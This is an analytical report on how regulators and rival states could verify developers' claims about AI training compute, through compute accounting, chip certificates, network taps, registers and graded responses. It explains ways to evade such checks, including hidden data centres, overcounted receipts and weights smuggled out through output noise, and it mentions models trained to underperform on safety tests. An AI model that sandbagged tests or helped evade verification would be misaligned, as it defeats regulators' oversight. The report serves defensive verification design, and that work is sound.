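High-end AI chips are easier for a verifier to account for than other inputs to training, because they have few other uses and thousands of them fill a large building. Electricity and water have many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that they are easy to hide.

### What has to be true

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four subgoals:

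| Subgoal | What the verifier has to establish | How a developer could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The declared work took place as described | Declare a training run that never happened, to cover for a secret one |
| 1.B | The declared work obeys the rule | Declare a model above the limit and hope that nobody notices |
| 2.A | Known data centres did no large undeclared work | Train a secret model on known chips and leave it out of the records |
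| 2.B | There are no large undeclared collections of chips | Train a secret model in a hidden data centre |

The certificate for K covers 1.A and 1.B for only one model. A claim about all the work on certain devices also needs 2.A. A state needs 2.B as well to show that it trained no larger model anywhere.

A developer that wants to cheat will choose the method that the verifier is least likely to detect. If the verifier would catch 95% of false records but only 20% of hidden data centres, the chance of detection is 20%. The developer could also split a secret run evenly between known and hidden chips, so that neither half looks large. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer, for example by halving the threshold for each subgoal.

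### One month in a data centre

Suppose that K's 85,000 chips belong to a data centre with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. In 30 days at full speed, they could do 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer submits receipts for 9 × 10²⁵, of which K accounts for 8.5 × 10²⁵. The unexplained remainder is

N × H × T × U − R,

where N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of each, T is the time in seconds and R is the total on the receipts. U is the highest average utilisation that the verifier cannot rule out.

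| U | Operations the chips could have done | Unexplained remainder | Enough for a new model above 10²⁵? | Enough for a new model above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 50% | 1.30 × 10²⁶ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 75% | 1.94 × 10²⁶ | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 100% | 2.59 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

At 40% utilisation, the rate K's chips sustained, a secret model could be above the European threshold but would be far below the Californian one. If the verifier has no evidence about utilisation, it has to allow for full speed. The remainder is then twice the compute K took, so the developer has proved very little, even if its receipts are honest and complete.

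The result therefore depends on how precisely the verifier knows the chips' idle time. At full speed, this data centre does 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours. To rule out a second model above the European threshold, the verifier can leave no more than 28 of the month's 720 hours unexplained, or about 4% of the chips' capacity. To rule out a new model above 10²⁶ operations, it can leave almost 39% unexplained.

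That margin disappears if the developer could train the secret model from a copy of K's weights, because the new model's total would include K's 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Another 1.5 × 10²⁵ would take it over the Californian threshold, so the verifier cannot leave more than that unexplained. The data centre passes if U is 40% but not if it is 41%.

Remainders also add up over time and across sites. If 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations go unexplained at one data centre every month, the developer could train a new model past 10²⁶ operations in eight months, or take K past that level in two. Ten such data centres could together train a new model of that size in one month, although each would pass its own check. The verifier therefore needs one running account for all of a developer's sites.

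A receipt that counts too few operations undermines the claim about K, but in the account the danger is a count that is too high, because it can hide undeclared work. A developer could add 10²⁵ operations to K's receipt, or submit the same job twice, and use the overcounted compute to train a secret model. If the devices can establish only that K took between 8 × 10²⁵ and 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the verifier should use the higher figure for the claim about K and the lower one in the account.

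### Measuring how hard the chips worked

No sensor outside a chip directly measures how fast the chip calculates. Utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the hardware, the software and the type of work. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to account for the compute despite this.

One method is to count chip-hours, for example with an electricity meter on each server. The verifier then calculates how many chip-hours the declared work would have taken if the developer had run it efficiently. In the example, the total is 72 million chip-hours. At a utilisation of 50%, which training commonly reaches, 9 × 10²⁵ operations take 50 million chip-hours. If the chips really ran at 40%, the same work took 62.5 million, and an honest developer could not explain the extra 12.5 million. The verifier could help slower developers reach the assumed efficiency, but between rival states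 this would mean transferring technology.

The verifier could also estimate the number of operations from power use. This estimate includes repeated calculations, which the receipts may leave out. If all the declared work was training that repeated the forward pass to save memory, the chips did about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and 3 × 10²⁵ of them would look unexplained. If the verifier allows for the repeats, a developer that avoids them can use the allowance to hide 3 × 10²⁵ operations of secret training. An agreement could limit repeats, though this would make training less efficient.

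The same power readings can also fit different jobs. In a simplified example from Baker and colleagues, the readings from server X could come from 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and those from server Y from 200 of A or 100 of B. The developer claims to have done 100 of A on X and 100 of B on Y, but it actually did 200 of B on X and 200 of A on Y, hiding half the work. The verifier could prevent this by rejecting any claimed combination this inefficient.

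The remaining option is to compare the detailed pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. The verifier could find the expected pattern by running the job on a trusted cluster. A developer might be able to run the job in fewer chip-hours while imitating its normal power pattern, and Baker and colleagues leave open how practical this would be.

None of these methods looks precise enough to distinguish 40% utilisation from 41%. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the speed of training varied by 1–2% with the time of day, which at 40% utilisation is 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. Baker and colleagues think sensors are best suited to agreements in which a small amount of undeclared work would do little harm. Sensors would also suit a limit well above anything the developer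 has declared. If L were 3 × 10²⁶, for example, the data centre would pass for the month even if inspectors could not rule out that its chips had run at full speed.

A gap in the account may be due to secret training or only to an inefficient month. The verifier could first ask for an explanation, then investigate the chips involved, and demand a temporary pause only if doubt remained.

### Missing certificates and work that is not AI

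If the chips sign a certificate for every job, the verifier may not need to estimate utilisation. The developer could still hide a certificate, so Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a count of the certificates it has issued. The count could only go up, which the chip could ensure by burning tiny fuses. The verifier asks for the count, signed together with a fresh challenge. If a chip reports 5,000 certificates and the developer has submitted 4,998 from it, two are missing. Alternatively, the chips could restrict their own functions until they receive confirmation that the verifier has their latest certificates.

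The count is reliable only if the chip that keeps it is secure. Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips are secure enough, and calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Some work in the account may have nothing to do with AI, because the same chips can simulate the weather or mine cryptocurrency. A developer could avoid the problem by moving these jobs to ordinary processors. Otherwise, the verifier could re-run samples of the work or classify it from its code and the way it moves data. Cryptocurrency mining is easy to check because the output proves that somebody did the work. If a job isn't sensitive, the developer can show it to the verifier. The verifier can also consider whether the developer's explanation is plausible. For example, a major AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations would look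 suspicious.

### Recording the traffic of a whole data centre

A secret model is of little use if its owner cannot get the weights, or the model's answers, out of the building. Network taps exploit this by recording traffic. In 2025, Baker and colleagues suggested recording random samples of the data that passes between servers or chips, since storing all of it would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. The same year, Harack and colleagues proposed "digital perimeters" that would commit a developer to a record of its cluster's traffic. The 2026 design by Cankaya and colleagues builds on both ideas and records hashes of all the traffic that enters or leaves a data centre.

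The procedure has four steps:

1. A gateway device on the links to the outside world overwrites any part of a packet's header that could carry a hidden message, such as the port number. It uses random values to which both sides have contributed.
2. The device releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that the developer cannot send messages through their timing.
3. The device hashes the content and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The developer receives a copy of this signal and can check that it contains nothing else.
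4. The verifier later picks hashes at random. The developer sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared work and checks that it produces exactly that traffic.

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Cankaya and colleagues argue that enough successful checks would show that the developer had no time or spare chips for hidden work. But that conclusion requires an estimate of how busy the chips were, which can't be measured directly from the traffic. They acknowledge that the gateway stops a developer from exporting the results of hidden work but not from doing it. A developer could therefore train a larger model and keep it inside the data centre, perhaps until an agreement ended.

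Cankaya and colleagues report only one test, a software simulation that ran at about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries about 2,500 times as much, or 100 gigabits a second. They point out that other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at that speed, and that the German stock exchange already uses similar equipment to record its traffic.

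Storage seems affordable. In the worst case considered, 100,000 chips produce 200 million tokens a second, each in its own packet. The verifier would store 200 petabytes of hashes a year and the developer 1,260 petabytes of data, which would need about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. Packing more tokens into each packet and more packets into each hash could reduce these amounts by several orders of magnitude.

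The biggest remaining leak is through the model's answers. Because a re-run doesn't match the original exactly, the facility has to tolerate small differences, and a developer could use them to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips could export a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. With 100,000 chips, K's two terabytes would take about nine days. Both figures assume that every chip is answering users and the developer controls all the answers. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would close this leak. By comparison, a developer that faked hardware failures to send messages could export only about a kilobit a day.

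### A design for states that trust no common chip

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya makes network taps part of a larger system. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. The draft assumes the developer and the verifier are rival states, each working with all of its own companies. The equipment should fit existing data centres, take weeks or months to install, and cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

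At least three small computing clusters would stand inside the developer's data centre, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party, so the two sides would not need a chip they both trust. Each cluster would receive the same records and repeat the same work, and they would release a verdict only if they all agreed. For the heavy calculations, each side could use fast AI chips that it doesn't trust. A simple, trusted processor would give these chips the inputs but not the developer's claimed result, so they could not copy it.

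For chips that run models for users, Cankaya would seal off groups of a few hundred and tap all the links in and out, which would make it much easier to show that those chips trained no large model. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 300 chips need more than a year at full speed to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so the verifier could rule out a new model above it without knowing how heavily the chips were used. The taps would have to stop groups from secretly exchanging training updates. Chips that train large models need a much larger perimeter, perhaps around the whole cluster, or taps on the links inside it, which carry far more traffic.

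An optional part of the system tests for spare memory. The verifier fills a machine's memory and drives with random data, then asks for the values at random positions and times the answers. Local memory responds in about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching data from another server adds one or two microseconds. A slow answer suggests that the machine has stored the random data elsewhere because something else is taking up its memory.

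Regular wiping might also prevent unexplained operations from adding up over several months, because a secret run would lose its weights each time unless the developer had a copy elsewhere. Filling a whole group's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its drives hours. Amodo has begun experiments with memory wiping. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that such a test can tell one server's memory from another's over a network.

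A developer might also try to bypass the taps by sending radio signals or varying the current in the power lines. Cankaya thinks keeping such channels below about a kilobit a second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At that rate, exporting K's weights would take about 500 years.

The system is a working draft, which Cankaya published to attract criticism. A claim that the chips trained no larger model depends on comparing the declared work with the chips' full capacity, but Cankaya only briefly sketches how to do this. Cankaya also expects that checking only total training compute would not be enough to stop covert development, so the system would collect evidence that identifies each workload.

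### Chips and sites that nobody declared

Taps and meters work only at sites that the verifier knows about, and Cankaya and colleagues' design does not cover undeclared sites. At the speed that K's chips sustained, about 8,000 chips could do 10²⁶ operations in a year. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so 8,000 chips would be about half a percent of that year's H100 shipments.

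A register of chips could help reveal such a diversion. Owners would declare their chips, and the verifier would regularly check the location and owner of a random sample, covering chips from manufacture until destruction. If half a percent of the registered chips were missing, 600 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Each chip would need an identifier that is hard to copy, so that an owner couldn't show the same chip twice. Chips sold before the register began are harder to trace, though Baker and colleagues think inspectors could perhaps find many of them.

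A register of sites would let inspectors visit data centres during construction and look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. States may worry that an enemy could use the list to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

To find sites that are not on the register, a verifier could use satellite images, suppliers' records and inspections of suspicious buildings. Baker and colleagues do not consider these methods reliable on their own, because a state could build underground or under water. Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run over many smaller sites, none of which needs to look like a large data centre. A chip register would still work, because the same number of chips would be missing. Taps at declared sites would record any training updates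 that passed through them, and the developer would have to explain that traffic, but links between undeclared sites would have no taps.

The people involved in a secret training run may be harder to hide than the chips. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. A secret site also needs builders, suppliers and maintenance workers. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office guarded by the verifier, where they can check the declarations about their own work and privately report anything false or missing. All visits would last the same amount of time, so the employer could not tell who had made a report.

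Such a programme needs no new hardware and could start long before a network of taps could. Its reliability is uncertain because a state could restrict the secret to a small, loyal group and watch its members closely. That group could become even smaller as AI systems take over more of the engineering, although somebody would probably still have to build and maintain the data centre.

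## What the claim reveals and what it leaves out

The developer wants the claim about K to reveal as little as possible, and the regulator wants it to show whether K needs attention. How much the claim reveals can mostly be calculated, but its usefulness to the regulator depends on how well training compute indicates danger, which is much harder to measure.

### How much the answers reveal

The claim answers one yes-or-no question, so it reveals at most one bit of information, and a full bit only if the verifier thought both answers equally likely. If the verifier was already 90% sure that K was below the limit, the answer reveals about half a bit on average. K's weights take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, so nobody could extract them through such answers.

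K's total is a much smaller secret, and a verifier allowed to choose the limits can find it quickly. Suppose the verifier is a rival that knows only that the total lies between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. It asks whether the total is below the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale, then keeps doing the same with the range that remains.

| Did K take fewer than this many operations? | Answer | Remaining range |
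|---|---|---|
| 3.16 × 10²⁵ | No | 3.16 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ |
| 5.62 × 10²⁵ | No | 5.62 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ |
| 7.50 × 10²⁵ | No | 7.50 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ |
| 8.66 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 7.50 × 10²⁵ to 8.66 × 10²⁵ |

After n questions, the top of the range is 10^(1/2ⁿ) times the bottom, so the gap is about 15% after four questions and about 0.2% after ten. Staying silent doesn't help a developer that normally proves whatever it can, because the rival will take silence to mean no.

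The rival can use the narrower range to work out other things about K. If it knows that K has a trillion parameters, the 6 × P × D formula and the original claim show only that K trained on fewer than 16.7 trillion tokens. The four answers narrow this to between 12.5 and 14.4 trillion.

Longer answers are riskier, and Baker and colleagues warn that even kilobytes of output could leak algorithms or small amounts of training data. They also suggest that the checking program restrict what a verifier's secret test may do, for example by letting it run the model but not read individual weights. Otherwise, the verifier could use its one bit to learn something the developer never agreed to reveal, such as whether K uses a particular architecture.

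### Number, timing and links

A series of certificates can reveal more than the statements in them. If the developer certifies every version it trains, the number of certificates shows how fast it works. The dates can also reveal how much compute a model used. Suppose a rival estimates from a site's power supply that the site holds about 85,000 chips, and sees the certificates for K and the previous model arrive 29 days apart. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the site would perform about 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, which is the total the developer wanted to hide.

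Links between certificates also reveal information. Claims that identify a parent model show which models the developer built on, and signatures from the same device suggest that two models came from the same site. Documents filed under different laws can also be combined. If a model has both a Californian certificate for 10²⁶ and a European notification, its total is between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. International agreements could add further limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements, and the four that give figures set limits on total training compute at 10²², 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷.

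Fixing the limits in advance is the most effective remedy. Four limits spaced evenly between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ on a logarithmic scale divide the range into five parts, and the top of each part is 58% above the bottom. If the verifier instead chooses four limits one after another, it can narrow the compute to one of 16 parts. Petrie and colleagues suggest a similar precaution for proofs of location, in which a device delays its replies until the measurement only just confirms that it is in the permitted region.

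A cap on the number of questions would also help, but it would have to cover all the regulators that might share their answers. It should also apply to each family of models as a whole. If the developer fine-tunes K slightly, the new model has a different hash but almost the same total, so a question about it reveals almost as much about K's total as a question about K.

The developer could hide when each run finished by sending its certificates in a batch at the end of each quarter. But a model might then be in use for up to three months before the regulator received its certificate. The rules could avoid this by requiring a certificate before any public release and allowing batches only for models that the developer keeps to itself.

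### Compute as a sign of danger

The main practical argument for a compute limit is that developers know early whether they will cross it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that developers can estimate training compute before training, when they set their budgets. Test results come only after development, and the effects on society only after release. A regulator that waited for either could not easily impose duties on the training itself.

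A limit would also leave most of the industry unaffected. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so only once or twice a year. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so checking compute would need the cooperation of relatively few firms.

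Outsiders cannot easily measure a developer's compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that they might have to monitor the developer's computing resources to do so. It also cites an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that a rule may achieve little if companies alone decide whether it applies to them. A signed claim would directly address this weakness.

The case against compute limits is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, as Ansari reports, and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. A fixed limit catches more and more models, including some that are no longer near the frontier. It can also miss capable models, because better algorithms reduce the compute developers need to reach a given level of ability. If the compute needed halved every year,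 a developer could match K with fewer than 10²⁵ operations in a little over three years. The developer could then truthfully claim to have stayed below 10²⁵ operations with a model as capable as those that once worried the regulator.

Limiting training runs could even speed up this progress. Aarne and Petrie observe that a state with many chips could use them to run AI research assistants that look for better algorithms. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed amount of compute can hold back a given capability indefinitely. In their view, the purpose of verification is to oversee the frontier, so that people can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before these capabilities spread.

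Developers have also changed how they use compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the compute for initial training as an example of a proxy that went wrong, because reinforcement learning and the compute used to run a model have become relatively more important. California's law and the European Commission's guidelines both include reinforcement learning, so the problem there is mainly how to count it. The compute used to run a model is a more serious gap. If K has a trillion parameters, it needs about 2 × 10¹² operations for each token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁵. A user who wants a better answer could have K make 100 attempts, reasoning for 100,000 tokens in each, and keep the best one. That would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, but the weights and the certificate would be the same.

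*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that no existing rule closes this gap, because every regime it surveyed bases its duties on training compute and none on inference compute. It also describes four ways Pistillo and Villalobos identified to build a model with frontier capabilities while staying below a training limit. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge a model it has already trained, or use unusually large amounts of compute when running the model. Counting the training of every parent model would include the earlier training in the first three cases, though the total might still be below the limit if these techniques save enough compute. A count of training operations cannot include the extra compute in the fourth case because it is used after training.

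Distillation creates a similar gap in the European rules, as in the earlier example of a small model that learned from a parent trained with fifty times the limit. A developer could also build one system from several models. It might train ten models with 9 × 10²⁵ operations each and send every request to the one best suited to it. Each model would qualify for a certificate below 10²⁶, although the whole system took 9 × 10²⁶. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the chips could not easily detect this. They expect smaller modules to perform worse, so a limit that took this approach into account could still be effective. They also suggest that regulators look for many similar training runs at the same time.

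Extra limits could close some of these gaps. One proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* would prohibit more than 10²³ operations of training after the initial run, and a device could prove compliance from the same receipts. Two other proposals would limit the speed of a computing cluster, one to 10¹⁹ operations a second and the other to 10²⁰. At a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, K's 85,000 chips would exceed the lower limit but not the higher one.

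### Obeying a rule that misses its purpose

Perfect cryptography and hardware could make a verifier certain that a developer trained a model with fewer than X operations. Baker and colleagues argue that somebody would still have to show that this limit prevents the harm the policy is about. A compute limit may not fully express a goal such as "preventing harmful capabilities". They suggest cautious limits where no precise rule is possible, reviewed regularly as knowledge improves.

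The usual reply is that a compute limit only has to determine which developers face closer scrutiny, not which models are dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of American banks with at least $250 billion in assets, which the Federal Reserve supervises more strictly. A bank of that size may be sound, but its failure would do more damage. Similarly, the amount of compute used to train a model could be a reason to examine it without implying that it is dangerous.

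This is a good argument for examining models above the limit, but a developer claims "fewer than L" to show that its model is below the limit and doesn't have to be examined. A limit that is too low creates extra paperwork for the developers of some harmless models. If the limit is too high, or if developers find ways to build more capable models with less compute, a dangerous model may escape examination even though its certificate is accurate. The claim is therefore reasonable grounds for exempting a developer from the heaviest duties, but not from reporting accidents or answering a regulator's questions.

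The reply is weaker when a treaty prohibits training above the limit. Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would require licensing or monitoring above 10²⁵ operations and prohibit training above 10²⁷. K would fall between the two limits, where inspectors would examine it by other means. No further examination takes place at 10²⁷, so the compute limit alone has to separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones. A state might still prefer such a rule to none, because limits on inputs such as compute are relatively feasible to check, according to Aarne and Petrie.

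### Test results in the same short form

A regulator that cares about capabilities could ask for a claim about those instead, such as "the model with hash H scored below 20% on test T". A protected device would run the test privately, as described earlier. Part of this already works. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software.

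The leak is again small if the limits are fixed. An exact score in whole percentages would reveal less than seven bits, and a verifier that could choose its own limits would need at most seven questions to find it. But the answer may be more sensitive than a compute total. If a developer cannot prove that its model scored low on a test of cyberattacks, a rival learns that the model is probably good at them.

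The claim would also need more detail than a claim about training compute. It would have to specify the exact version of the test and how much compute the model could spend on each question. Otherwise, a developer could test the model with short answers and let its own staff use it with much longer ones.

Cheating is the greatest difficulty, because a developer that wants a low score can train its model to underperform. Petrie and colleagues say that making tests robust against this is a very difficult open problem. Keeping the questions secret is not enough, because the developer could still train the model to do badly on the whole subject. The training records might show that no such training took place, but Petrie and colleagues expect this to be very hard to verify without exposing secrets. A high score on a secret test of skill is much harder to fake, but regulators worried about dangerous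 capabilities usually want proof that a model scores low.

Tests may also miss dangers that nobody has thought of, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using them to adjust the compute limit over time rather than as the main trigger for halting development. This seems the most sensible way to combine the two claims. The compute limit would decide which models must take the tests. If models just below the limit started to score as highly as models that used to be well above it, the regulator would have evidence that the limit was too high. The regulator would have to test some exempt models to collect that evidence.

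### What an investigator loses

An investigator usually uses each finding to decide what to examine next. An unusual count in hall B's receipts might lead the investigator to check that hall's logs, then to talk to an engineer who can explain them. A bare pass gives the investigator no leads, and the checking program tests only for problems that its designers foresaw. Baker and colleagues contrast such fixed programs with human or AI auditors, who can design a new test after seeing the result of the last one. AI auditors could have their memories wiped afterwards, but it is unclear when they will be reliable enough.

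A bare "fail" is hardly more useful, because it leaves the cause unknown. Baker and colleagues mention an intermediate option in which auditors receive a fixed amount of extra information, such as which part of a declaration needs a closer look. If the device chose from a list of eight causes, including a missing receipt and an invalid signature, its answer would reveal at most three more bits. That seems a very good trade for the developer too, since an honest developer could quickly find and correct a fault.

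A mistake in the rule itself is harder to notice, because every certificate may be correct. Suppose ten developers each use a large private model to train a small one, and all ten small models stay below 10²⁵ FLOP under the European rules for distillation. Somebody who read the training records would soon notice the pattern, but a regulator who saw only ten passing certificates would probably conclude that the limit was working well.

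A protected device could help by publishing a yearly count of certified models that used distillation, without naming them. But there are so few frontier developers that even this count might point to one company.

Accident reports would give the regulator evidence independent of the certificates. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends requiring developers to report harmful incidents and allowing users to do so, because regulators could then learn about dangers that nobody had predicted. If models with valid certificates kept appearing in these reports, the regulator would need to reconsider the limit. The California report warns that compliance with mandatory reporting has sometimes been low in other fields. Reuel and colleagues caution more generally that relying on technical fixes alone for problems that are partly about values can weaken democratic oversight.

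### Responding to an unclear result

A verifier that could only accept a claim or accuse the developer of cheating would have to treat every fault as a crisis. Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe responses. Applied to a certificate for K that fails because of a problem in hall B, they might look like this:

| Response | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | The developer explains the problem | Little |
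| Focused investigation | The verifier checks more of hall B's work and interviews more of its staff | Time and disruption |
| More intrusive checks | The tests release more information, and more people may read the records | Loss of secrets |
| Precautionary pause | The developer switches off some or all of its AI chips | Lost computing time |
| Partial penalty | The other parties impose a reduced penalty, or impose one only some of the time | Possible injustice to an honest developer |

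Arms control offers precedents for the milder responses. Some treaties set up permanent commissions of experts to discuss misunderstandings and technical violations before they become disputes. The International Atomic Energy Agency deals with some unclear findings by taking a new inventory of a nuclear facility, which is slow and expensive. An honest party has a reason to keep good records if it could face such an investigation.

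Baker and colleagues would begin more intrusive checks with the developer's own employees, who may already have access to the records, and involve the verifier's staff only if doubts remained. This order delays the loss of secrets as long as possible.

A pause that switched off K's 85,000 chips would cost about $4 million a day at $2 per chip-hour. It would show only that nobody was continuing a violation on those chips, because the violation could continue in a hidden data centre.

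Partial penalties are meant for a developer that commits many small violations, each with a plausible excuse. Ten unexplained gaps of 10²⁵ operations add up to 10²⁶. If each gap carried a 20% chance of a penalty, the developer would have an 11% chance of avoiding a penalty altogether. An honest developer with faulty equipment would face the same odds, so the penalties should be small enough for an honest developer to bear.

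A rival state might also call results unclear to gain access to the records. An agreement could limit this by specifying which response each kind of failure justifies and by capping the number of intrusive checks per year. Without such terms, the first disputed result could expose the information that the short claim was meant to keep private.

### Who controls the limit and the code

Limits have to change when they become outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that any legal threshold for audits must be open to revision, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* says regulators should be able to revise limits quickly. But a new limit can reveal more about existing models. If a government lowered the limit from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁵ and K's developer could not renew its certificate, everyone would learn that K's total was between the two. A government that could change the limit at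 any time could repeat the halving search this way. To prevent this, a new limit could apply only to models whose training begins after the change.

Whoever controls the counting program can change what counts toward the limit without changing the limit itself. If a new version stopped counting the compute spent on discarded synthetic data, a developer with a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ might qualify for a certificate saying its total was below 10²⁶. A change to what the program counts should therefore need the same approval as a change to the limit. Security fixes need to be faster, so they could require fewer signatures, but the signers would still have to read the code, since somebody could present a change in the counting rule as a security fix.

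Shared control creates a danger when the chips themselves enforce the limit. Aarne and Petrie describe an agreement in which chips accept new rules only if all or most of the member states have signed them, so no state can abandon the rules by rewriting them alone. But a state might secretly find a way to defeat the devices and then refuse to sign the fix. That state could then ignore rules that still bound every other state. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of this could make such an agreement unacceptable to major states.

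They expect an agreement based only on verification to be more stable in most circumstances. If one state stops complying and the others find out, they can immediately stop too, so the first gains less of a head start. The short claim suits this kind of agreement because it is meant to inform the other side and does not block any computing.

Developers may also worry that a device they accept for a compute limit will later be used to demand more information. In the original flexHEG vision, the chips would permanently refuse certain kinds of update. Petrie and colleagues consider this infeasible for early versions, because engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely and write a permanent layer of firmware with almost no mistakes. The signers could instead promise not to approve such updates, but Petrie and Aarne note that this promise is hard to check. Proving that nobody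 had approved one would probably require evidence from every device that holds the signing key.

Even when a chip owner can refuse to send a claim, a government could punish the refusal. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that states commit to using the system only against genuine threats to international security, and write protections against abuse into their laws or even their constitutions.
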